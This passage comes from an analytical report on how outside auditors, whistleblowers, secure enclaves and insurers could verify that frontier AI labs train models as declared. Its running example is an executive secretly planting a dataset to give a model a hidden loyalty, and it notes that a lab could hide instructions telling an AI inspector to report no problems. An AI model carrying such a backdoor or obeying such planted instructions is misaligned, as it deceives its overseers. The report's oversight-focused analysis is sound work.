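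Rewards can make reporting more attractive. In 2023, the SEC awarded about $600 million to people who had reported violations of US securities law. It pays them between 10% and 30% of the fines their information helped bring about. An undeclared training run may not lead to any fine, so a similar scheme for AI labs would need another source of money, such as a fund that the lab pays into before the audit begins. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use, but they haven't tested their proposal at a lab. They also cite a 2024 report of AI companies suppressing whistleblowers, which is a reason not to rely on a reporting channel that the lab runs.

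Rewards could tempt people to invent accusations, but an auditor with good records can check specific ones. If someone reports that an engineer retrained N-3 on a particular weekend, the auditor knows which 512 chips to ask about, which two days of power readings to examine and which model's fingerprint to compare.

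## Protecting trade secrets and security during an audit

To check a lab's training, an auditor has to read data, code and staff messages that the lab keeps secret for good reasons. Labs will resist an audit that puts those secrets at risk, so the auditor needs a way to examine them without spreading them. Most available methods for doing this also limit what the auditor can find out.

### What the labs stand to lose

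A lab's training methods are among its most valuable secrets. Anthropic describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and says some of what it withholds could also help malicious actors. In November 2026, a UK parliamentary committee asked the company why it had redacted METR's assessment of its research. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She declined to give the committee the full report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

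A training recipe is also easier to take out of a lab than a model. An auditor couldn't memorise a trillion weights, but could remember that the lab doubled the share of code in its data halfway through a run, and use the idea in a later job. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors who work for several labs could spread information between those labs.

Each additional person with access to a lab's records gives thieves another target. GajShield's *Attackers steal METR API key and consume AI credits* reports that the stolen key was on a METR researcher's personal cloud server and that the thieves used about $600,000 worth of credits. The harm was limited because the researcher had no access to METR's most sensitive information. If an auditor's stolen login allowed changes to a lab's training data, the thief could use it to poison a model. Auditors can avoid this by using read-only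 accounts. When a test requires an attempt to change records, a lab employee can make the attempt while the auditor watches.

A lab may not have the right to share all of its training data with an auditor. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI's statement that it trained its o3 and o4-mini models partly on information from users and information it accesses through partnerships with third parties. Licences may forbid the lab to show such material to an auditor, and privacy law may restrict who can read it. Export controls may also bar foreign nationals from seeing some information, so an auditor's citizenship could matter.

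Classified work is harder to audit because an auditor without a security clearance can't lawfully read it. The lab should still declare the size and fingerprint of any classified dataset, and the auditor should state in the opinion that nobody examined its contents. Otherwise an executive could hide a dataset by calling it classified.

These are strong reasons not to publish training records, but weaker reasons to refuse an audit. Anthropic gives evaluators deep access because it can't show everything to the public. Companies also routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

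### Which records are most sensitive

An approval log is much less sensitive than a data mixture, the list of how much of each kind of data a lab uses and when. The table shows what a leak of each record could reveal and how an auditor might examine it safely.

| Record | What a leak could reveal | Safer way to examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of datasets and checkpoints | Almost nothing | The auditor keeps copies outside the lab. |
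| Approval records | Staff names, project dates | The auditor keeps copies with code names for projects. |
| Job records and power readings | How much computing each project gets | The auditor reads them on a lab-issued device. |
| Training code, settings and data mixture | The recipe | One or two auditors read them in a secure room. |
| Training examples | Personal or licensed text, expensive data | The auditor reads samples on site and searches the rest with software. |
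| Graders and reinforcement learning tasks | How to copy the training or exploit its weaknesses | The auditor runs tests on the lab's computers. |
| Weights | The whole model | The auditor tests the model but can't copy it. |

The least sensitive records are a good place to start. An auditor can match every file in a run to its approval without learning the data mixture, then ask to open any file that doesn't match. This check would miss a poisoned dataset that someone had approved, so the auditor still has to read some of the data.

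Even a fingerprint can reveal a short secret. If a lab publishes the fingerprint of a file that contains only its learning rate, a rival can hash every plausible learning rate until one matches. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and later giving that number to the auditor.

### Reading rooms and lab-issued devices

The simplest protection is to keep the records inside the lab. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the premises under controlled conditions or use monitored, lab-issued devices. Anthropic gave METR's embedded team company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Such arrangements are slow and hard to extend to many auditors. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need scalable technical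 infrastructure and simpler procedures.

They also let the lab watch the auditor. Suppose Ines, the hypothetical auditor, searches for the chief executive's name on a lab laptop. Someone loyal to the executive could see the search and remove dataset D overnight. The search tool could also have excluded dataset D from the start.

Ines can reduce both risks by fingerprinting every file before she searches anything and storing the list of fingerprints outside the lab. She should use her own fingerprinting program, short enough for the lab's security team to read first, and compare the list with the training cluster's records. If she can see only what the lab's tool displays, she has to state in her opinion that it depends on that tool. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that also stop the lab from observing or influencing an auditor's tests.

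### A small team with a duty of confidentiality

An auditing firm can restrict the most sensitive records to a few of its own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Companies considering a merger similarly use "clean teams", who read the other company's secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could likewise keep staff who have read one lab's training recipe from advising another lab.

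Labs can also ask for evidence that the auditor's own security is sound. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the design of the security controls on its evaluation platform, but not whether they worked over time.

Splitting a lab's secrets among auditors makes a leak less damaging, but it can also hide problems. If one auditor reads the data and another reads the approvals, neither may notice that a file has no approval. They can catch this by sharing a list of file fingerprints. At least one person still needs to see both the contents and the context, because a dataset that favours the chief executive looks more suspicious if the chief executive requested it.

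A non-disclosure agreement adds legal penalties for leaks. It should also specify in advance what the auditor may report, including the conclusion, the scope and any refusal of access. Existing agreements let labs redact some material, though METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Barring the auditor from publishing the data mixture does little harm to an opinion about training, but the opinion would be worthless if the auditor could not report that an undeclared dataset was used in the training run.

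### Full reports and public summaries

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a summary, and the auditor would confirm that it is fair.

That confirmation matters because an accurate summary can still mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an Anthropic report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up was not yet a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

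Auditors can at least tell readers which conclusions rest on evidence that readers can't check. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report. METR tried to indicate wherever nonpublic evidence had informed its conclusions.

An auditor's opinion on training should be easier to publish than an estimate of research speed, because a statement such as "Run 2 used only the declared data, code and settings" does not reveal what those were. The auditor should be more careful about who receives the full report, which could show a guilty executive how any tampering was found and which employees had talked. If the evidence implicates an executive, the auditor should report to independent directors or a regulator before that executive sees anything.

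### AI tools that answer agreed questions

Software could read the secret files so that no outsider has to. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) argues that a capable model could act as a trusted third party if the system around it allowed only certain outputs, but that the necessary safeguards are only partly achievable so far.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) presents a prototype in which an AI inspector searches a company's private files inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor. The inspector gives an outsider one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error. The company fingerprints every file beforehand, and the inspection stops if a file changes.

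The outsider gets about 40 questions. An answer with four possible values carries at most two bits of information, so a session can leak no more than

40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits

This is far too little information to copy a trillion-weight model, which takes up about 16 trillion bits. But a training recipe contains short secrets, such as the learning rate. A rival could find it almost exactly with 20 yes-or-no questions, which are enough to pick out one value from about a million. The lab would therefore want to approve the questions as well as limit their number, which would let it veto the ones it fears.

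Rowstron tested the prototype on the public code of 21 computer science papers. When he paired each set of code with the wrong paper, the system correctly answered that the code didn't implement the paper and hadn't produced its results. But 18 of its answers about the code itself, such as whether it was complete or well written, changed when the paper changed, although the code was the same. The test used an emulated enclave and sent material outside it to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so it didn't demonstrate the full protection.

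A dishonest lab could hide instructions in its files that tell the AI inspector to report no problems. Rowstron concedes that this might work but argues that it would leave signed evidence. However, only the inspected company can decrypt the detailed log, so an outsider might need a court order to read it.

The prototype also lets the inspected company supply the access key for the AI model it prefers as the inspector. In a lab audit, the auditor should choose the model, because one built by the lab could have the same hidden loyalty it is supposed to find. The auditor also has to compare the files' fingerprints with the lab's declaration and run records, in case the lab has left out dataset D.

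### What the enclave trials tested

Enclaves can also protect both sides when an auditor has secret tests. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Each side first offered a mock version of its secret asset, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real assets. Both sides then approved the code, sent their encrypted assets to the enclave, and shut it down after it returned the results.

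The pilot used stand-ins for secret assets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds of computation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later acknowledged that the pilot hadn't reached the central milestone of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

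Google's 2026 trials used real secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and, separately, by Singapore's AI safety institute.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 trial with AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Test material | Five rows of a biology dataset | Unreleased questions about hazards such as weapons and cyberattacks |
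| Hardware | NVIDIA H100 on Microsoft's cloud | One NVIDIA H100 on Google's cloud |
| What the evaluator could see | The code, the model's full architecture and the results | Some of the code, and the model's answers, but not its weights |
| What the model's owner could see | The code, but not the institute's data | Neither the questions nor the answers |

The newer trial still required AVERI to trust Google. The method allows a lab to hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Removing Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the chip's report on the software it was running. An auditor who suspects a lab's leaders should have someone outside the lab verify that report.

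For a training audit, the lab could load its post-training data into an enclave, and Ines could load a secret list of suspicious phrases. She would learn how many examples matched, and the lab wouldn't learn what she had searched for. Like any hardware attestation, the enclave's report wouldn't prove that the data were real, so the program would have to fingerprint the data for comparison with the training run. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) says they relocate trust rather than eliminate it.

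No published trial has used an enclave to audit a frontier lab's training records. Trask and colleagues think the main obstacles are now legal agreements and code review rather than computing speed, though large models will need enclaves that span many machines. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect developers' and data owners' secrets, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

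### How banks and nuclear sites admit inspectors

Amodei has cited embedded bank supervisors as a precedent for evaluators inside labs. US examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, but federal law makes it a crime for them to disclose borrowers' names or loan collateral without permission. The law also lets a bank give its regulator legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else, so the bank has less reason to withhold them.

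Banks can show privileged legal advice to banking agencies without losing the privilege, but that rule doesn't cover private evaluators. A lab that shows its lawyers' advice to an auditor may have to reveal it later in a lawsuit. Labs could use contracts to hold auditors to the same duty of secrecy as bank examiners, but it would take legislation to extend the privilege rule to auditors or give them a right of entry that labs can't revoke.

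Nuclear safeguards offer a closer model for handling technical secrets. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries aren't diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. Under the agency's standard safeguards agreement, a country can keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises if inspectors can readily examine it there. The Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access, also lets countries restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets. But those restrictions must not prevent the checks needed to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

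Nuclear inspectors can often measure uranium without learning how a plant's equipment works, but a poisoned dataset may itself be part of the training recipe a lab wants to protect. The Additional Protocol's rule would still suit an audit contract. Under it, a lab could conceal its learning rate, but if it concealed something the auditor needed to rule out an undeclared dataset, the lab would have to offer another way to check. If it offered none, the auditor would report that part of the declaration as unverified.

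## Who the auditors are, who pays them and what they may publish

The outsiders who examine frontier labs are mostly small research organisations, each working under terms agreed with the lab. Those terms determine what the outsiders see and how much of it the public learns. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work for an international agency and get their powers from treaties.

### METR inside Anthropic

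METR, the nonprofit that investigated the July incident at OpenAI, appears to have the deepest access of any outside evaluator. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

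It is less clear whether METR can inspect the training data, code and run records. A risk-assessment team may never need to trace a post-training dataset to its approval, so the same access as that team may not be enough to audit training. Under Amodei's broader September pledge, as SE Gyges quotes it, embedded evaluators would also "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". If Anthropic committed to a declared training process, checking that it followed the process would fit that description, but the lab hasn't announced such a task for METR.

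METR has some protection against misleading redactions. In its October assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR has also published unfavourable findings. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a survey the lab had relied on. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the lab's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold.

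Anthropic widened METR's access five months after the May review, which suggests that an evaluator can criticise the lab and keep its access. But neither review accused anyone of wrongdoing, and a report that the chief executive had secretly added a dataset would be a much harder test.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

After the July incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations to begin the assessments. Their tasks differ considerably, as the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and the assessors' own announcements show.

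| Assessor | Task | What it may see of training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether training encourages it. | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions during training |
| METR | It looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the lab's own tests may have missed. A second assessment, of monitoring, is planned. | Samples of checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts, monitoring records |
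| Transluce | Its staff spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. | Selected post-training tests, many transcripts from earlier training runs |
| Goodfire | Its researchers study models' internals to help monitor and debug training runs. | Model internals |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor in OpenAI's programme can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

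Apollo's rules on interviews would seriously hinder a search for tampering. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. An engineer who wanted to report a secret order from the chief executive would therefore have little reason to trust this channel. OpenAI calls its confirmation an "attestation", but in accounting terms it is closer to a written representation, because it comes from the company under examination.

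If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its working conditions as essential to the agreement. Apollo has already had to use the right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching firm findings.

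OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's two planned reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce is under a stricter limit and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In Forethought's example, a disloyal chief executive would pass a loyalty on through such models. Transluce's unredacted findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside management.

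*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but when assessors find evidence of tampering, it could give the culprit time to destroy records unless the auditor already has copies. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they worried about their trade secrets.

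### Nobody has the job of checking a declared process

None of the auditing tasks announced at Anthropic or OpenAI includes verifying that training followed a declared process. Apollo's work comes closest, because it will examine records of interventions during training and test OpenAI's claim that training did not encourage subversion. But that claim is about the effects of training, and it could be true even if the lab broke its own rules. For example, dataset D, the hypothetical dataset that favours a chief executive, might not teach a model to subvert anything. Apollo might also never see dataset D, because its access covers only relevant training data, and the lab could leave the dataset out if it decides what is relevant.

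Labs have also given evaluators little to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Her argument is strongest for the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled measure. It applies less to whether a training run used a particular file, which is a much simpler question.

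Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This approach would suit a developer's declaration of how it trains a model, but to check the declaration, evaluators would need every file a training run read and the approvals for each file.

Google and Meta have let outsiders examine them in less depth. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in sharing their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public details could appear in the public one. The shared access let METR compare the four labs, but METR assessed risk and did not check training records.

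### Who pays

A company that needs an audit usually chooses the auditor, negotiates the scope and pays the fee. This gives an auditor who wants to be hired again a reason to avoid upsetting management, as Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron showed.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the nonprofit takes no compensation for its risk assessments. METR is funded by donations, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce, also a nonprofit, is not accepting payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and office space.

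Refusing a fee doesn't give an evaluator control over the scope of its work. OpenAI reviews and approves the Transluce staff who take part, and decides whether to grant any requests for further access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined and document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

Auditors can also depend on labs for access. The labs that METR assesses give it free use of their models, and much of its research would be impossible without their cooperation. This gives the labs leverage over METR even though they don't pay it.

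Personal relationships are another difficulty. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from auditing Anthropic if it had to meet the standards set for accountants. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it discloses any conflict it can't mitigate. Disclosing a friendship lets readers take it into account, but the evaluator may still hesitate to accuse a friend.

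Commercial assessors have different conflicts of interest. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the lab they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on one lab, but it has agreed to invest alongside Anthropic in evaluation, so it has a reason to preserve that partnership.

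### Remedies, and how they have worked elsewhere

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that labs can't shop around for a lenient firm. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the labs. One possibility is a fund that every frontier lab pays into, with someone other than the labs choosing the auditor.

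The best test of making auditors independent of the firms they audit comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

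The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much who paid the auditors mattered by itself. The rechecks would also be harder to copy in AI, because a second team can measure the same chimney again, but a second AI auditor can repeat the work only if the lab has kept its data and checkpoints.

Financial auditors in the United States are only partly independent of the companies they audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the board's audit committee, rather than management, to appoint and oversee the auditor, but the company still pays. A lab's board could adopt the same rule immediately, provided the chief executive doesn't control the board.

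Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditing firms. Sarbanes-Oxley has a narrow version, which bars a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for that firm in the previous year. Few people understand both frontier training and auditing, and many of them have worked at a lab, so long cooling-off periods could leave auditors short of staff. A shorter ban could apply to most staff, with a longer one for those who lead an audit or sign the opinion.

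Auditors also need oversight. The proposal includes an accreditation programme with several tiers and speciality endorsements, and a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the firms that audit US listed companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper. Those organisations might gain work from such a system, but would also have to submit to it.

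There is fairly encouraging evidence that PCAOB inspections improve audits. Some countries long refused to let the PCAOB inspect their accounting firms, which gave researchers a comparison group. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect reported more material weaknesses and more often expressed doubt that a client would survive. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The countries differed in other ways, so inspection may not fully explain these results.

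The body that oversees auditors can be compromised too. KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, through former PCAOB staff it had hired, and used them to improve its paperwork before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating by its staff on training exams. A body that inspected AI auditors would therefore need cooling-off rules for its employees, and should choose some inspections at the last minute.

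### What each profession lacks

The White House accord doesn't define the qualifications of assessors. Desai, the chief executive of the security assessment firm Schellman, argues that it also doesn't define what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two labs could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate. Her firm sells such assurance and would benefit from these requirements.

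Her argument is still sound. For example, she questions the objectivity of a firm that assesses controls it helped design, and the same reasoning would apply to Goodfire if it gave an opinion on a training run it had helped debug.

Desai also points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. An audit of training needs both kinds of expertise, along with security testing. The table compares what each profession typically contributes.

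| Profession | What it does well | What it typically lacks for auditing training |
|---|---|---|
| AI evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Drawing out hidden behaviour, reading transcripts, judging what data might teach a model | Experience of testing whether controls worked over a whole period, and established professional rules on evidence and independence |
| Accounting firms | Tracing records to approvals, choosing samples, questioning management's statements | The ability to read training code or recognise a biased grader |
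| Security assessors | Testing access rights, protecting logs, simulating attacks | The ability to judge a dataset that an authorised person added |

Individual firms may have hired people to fill these gaps, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia. In an audit of run 2, an accountant might find that dataset D had no approval, and a security tester might show that an executive's account could edit the logs. A machine learning researcher would then work out what the 3,000 examples in dataset D teach the model. One lead auditor should see all three findings and sign the opinion.

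## Insurers as verifiers

An insurer that covers a frontier lab may have to pay if someone tampers with a model and the victims sue. Although the lab pays the premium, an insurer that misjudges the risk can lose far more than it earns, so it has a commercial reason to look closely at how the lab trains its models.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers could make AI developers more careful. Insurance can also make developers less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. Insurers reduce harm only if their checks more than offset this effect, which economists call moral hazard. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, though AIUC did not fund the research.

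### How a policy could open a lab's records

An insurer can question an applicant before selling a policy. On applications for crime insurance, which covers theft by employees, insurers commonly ask whether the person who signs cheques also reconciles the bank account. An insurer could ask a lab whether one person can both add a post-training dataset and approve the model's release, who can edit the training logs, and how often executives suspended a rule in the past year.

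The answers are only written representations, so the insurer could also make inspection a condition of cover. Its own engineer might match every file in a training run to an approval before the policy starts and at each renewal. A lab that refused would go without cover and could lose business. Trout reports that AI developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large companies.

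The insurer can then charge a lab less for coverage if it has verified the lab's controls. It can also set a deductible, so that the lab pays the first part of any loss.

A company that gives its insurer false answers can lose its cover. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed. A lab would run the same risk if its chief executive signed a false statement about training. But cancellation can leave victims with nobody to pay them. A compulsory insurance scheme could make the insurer pay them anyway and recover the money from the lab, as many countries do with car insurance.

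Insurers have a mixed record in this role. Trout cites cases in which they enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. In other cases they underpriced risks to win market share, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

### Inspecting nuclear plants

American nuclear power is a useful precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of large reactors must carry liability insurance. They buy it from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies whose engineers inspect the plants.

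*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, draws lessons from this arrangement for AI. Because cover is compulsory, an operator can't avoid the inspectors by going uninsured. Pooling prevents rival insurers from winning the business by inspecting less. The pool can also give safety advice freely, since no competitor can copy it or attract customers who find it a nuisance. Nuclear insurers model how accidents could happen, so they can set a price without a long record of past accidents.

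Government inspectors also visit these plants, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety is due to insurers. A nuclear operator also wants much the same thing as the inspector, since it would lose its plant in a meltdown. This further weakens the comparison with AI, because a chief executive who has ordered a secret loyalty wants the inspector to fail to find it.

### Exclusions and cover in 2026

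Most insurance policies held by AI developers were not written with AI in mind. A developer may have technology errors and omissions insurance for faulty products, general liability insurance for injuries and damaged property, and cyber insurance. Trout found that very few of these policies expressly covered AI risks, but brokers expected them to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false answers and copyright violations. Courts also tend to side with the policyholder when a policy is ambiguous.

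Insurers have responded by adding exclusions. Trout cites a November 2025 notice that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, would introduce exclusions for generative AI. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (2026), Rosanes warns that disputes over AI agents may already be forming under conventional policies. Insurers are also looking at how their customers manage AI. *Aon's AI diagnostic targets the governance gap insurers are watching* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that insurers have refused cover to companies without documented AI oversight.

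The gap is much wider for catastrophes. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a foreign intelligence agency corrupted a model, the insurer might argue that this was a war-like act.

Some companies sell insurance specifically for AI. AIUC launched in July 2025 with insurance for AI agents and a standard called AIUC-1, which it describes as "SOC-2 for AI agents", according to Insurance Journal (2025). One of its founders, Rajiv Dattani, was previously chief operating officer of METR. Another, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that systems that pass an AIUC-1 audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers do for cars with airbags. A training audit would need this kind of incentive, which would work only if the standard examined training.

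### What AIUC-1 examines

AIUC-1 is a standard for deployed AI agents. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, reproduces that month's release of the standard, which has 51 requirements in force. They mainly cover what an agent may do, what data it can reach, how it responds to attacks and what happens when it fails. Outside testers must check the agent for harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorised actions at least every three months.

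A few requirements come close to training, but none would establish training-process integrity.

| Requirement | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A001, input data | A policy on using customers' data for training | All other training data |
| B007, access | Limits on who can reach training datasets and model settings, with quarterly reviews | What people with permission did to the data |
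| B008, deployment | Optional checksums or signatures to detect altered model files | How the lab made the original file |
| E004, accountability | A named approver for changes such as choosing a new model | Any specific rule for approving datasets or training runs |
| E006, suppliers | Checks on a model supplier's data handling, security and compliance | Whether the supplier followed a declared training process |
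| E017, transparency | Optional documents on where data came from and how the model behaves | Independent tests of whether the documents are true |
| F001 and F002, misuse | The model developer's own test results on cyberattacks and weapons | Hidden loyalties |

A company could meet all of these requirements with an agent built on a secretly loyal model. The quarterly tests might reveal the loyalty by chance, but the testers would have no training records to guide their search. AIUC-1 also recommends limiting what companies publish about their training data, to avoid helping attackers. This makes public checking harder, though it wouldn't prevent a confidential audit.

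AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone can't show whether a particular deployment is well controlled. Testing a deployment also can't show how the lab trained the model. AIUC recommends that authorities and industry work towards consistent disclosures by model suppliers and shared assurance of their work. An attestation of training would fit this recommendation, and each customer's insurer could rely on it instead of inspecting the lab separately.

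In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retests of its agents. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It still does not cover training unless the company chooses to include its training systems in the SOC 2 examination.

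Early certificates have gone to products that use AI. BlackLine, which supplies accounting software, said in November that it was the first financial operations platform built on AI agents to earn one (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). The certificate is evidence about BlackLine's agents, not about the lab that trained the model behind them.

AIUC's overlapping roles are another reason for caution. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The company seeking certification chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.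 AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if certified agents failed. That is reasonable for failures that lead to insurance claims, but a hidden loyalty may never lead to a claim.

### Is a planted loyalty insurable?

Insurers usually estimate a risk from past losses, and there is no loss history for secret loyalties in frontier models. The expected annual loss on a policy is

*E* = *p* × *L*

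where *p* is the chance of a claim in a year and *L* is the payout. Suppose a policy would pay $10 billion. If *p* is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 million a year, and if *p* is one in 100, it is $100 million. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures. If verified controls halved the risk, the fair discount could be anything from $500,000 to $50 million. The lower figure is only half the minimum estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit.

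Nuclear insurers had few accidents to study, so they modelled what could cause one. An AI insurer could use red-team exercises to estimate how often planted data gets past a lab's controls. But those exercises wouldn't show how likely an executive is to plant data, which depends on ambition and opportunity.

The damage could also exceed what insurers can pay. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial cover for one company at about $20 billion. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of around $1.1 trillion, which also has to support their other policies. One corrupted model could harm thousands of customers at once, so their claims would arrive together. If the model's loyalty helped someone seize power, there might be no independent court left to order insurers to pay.

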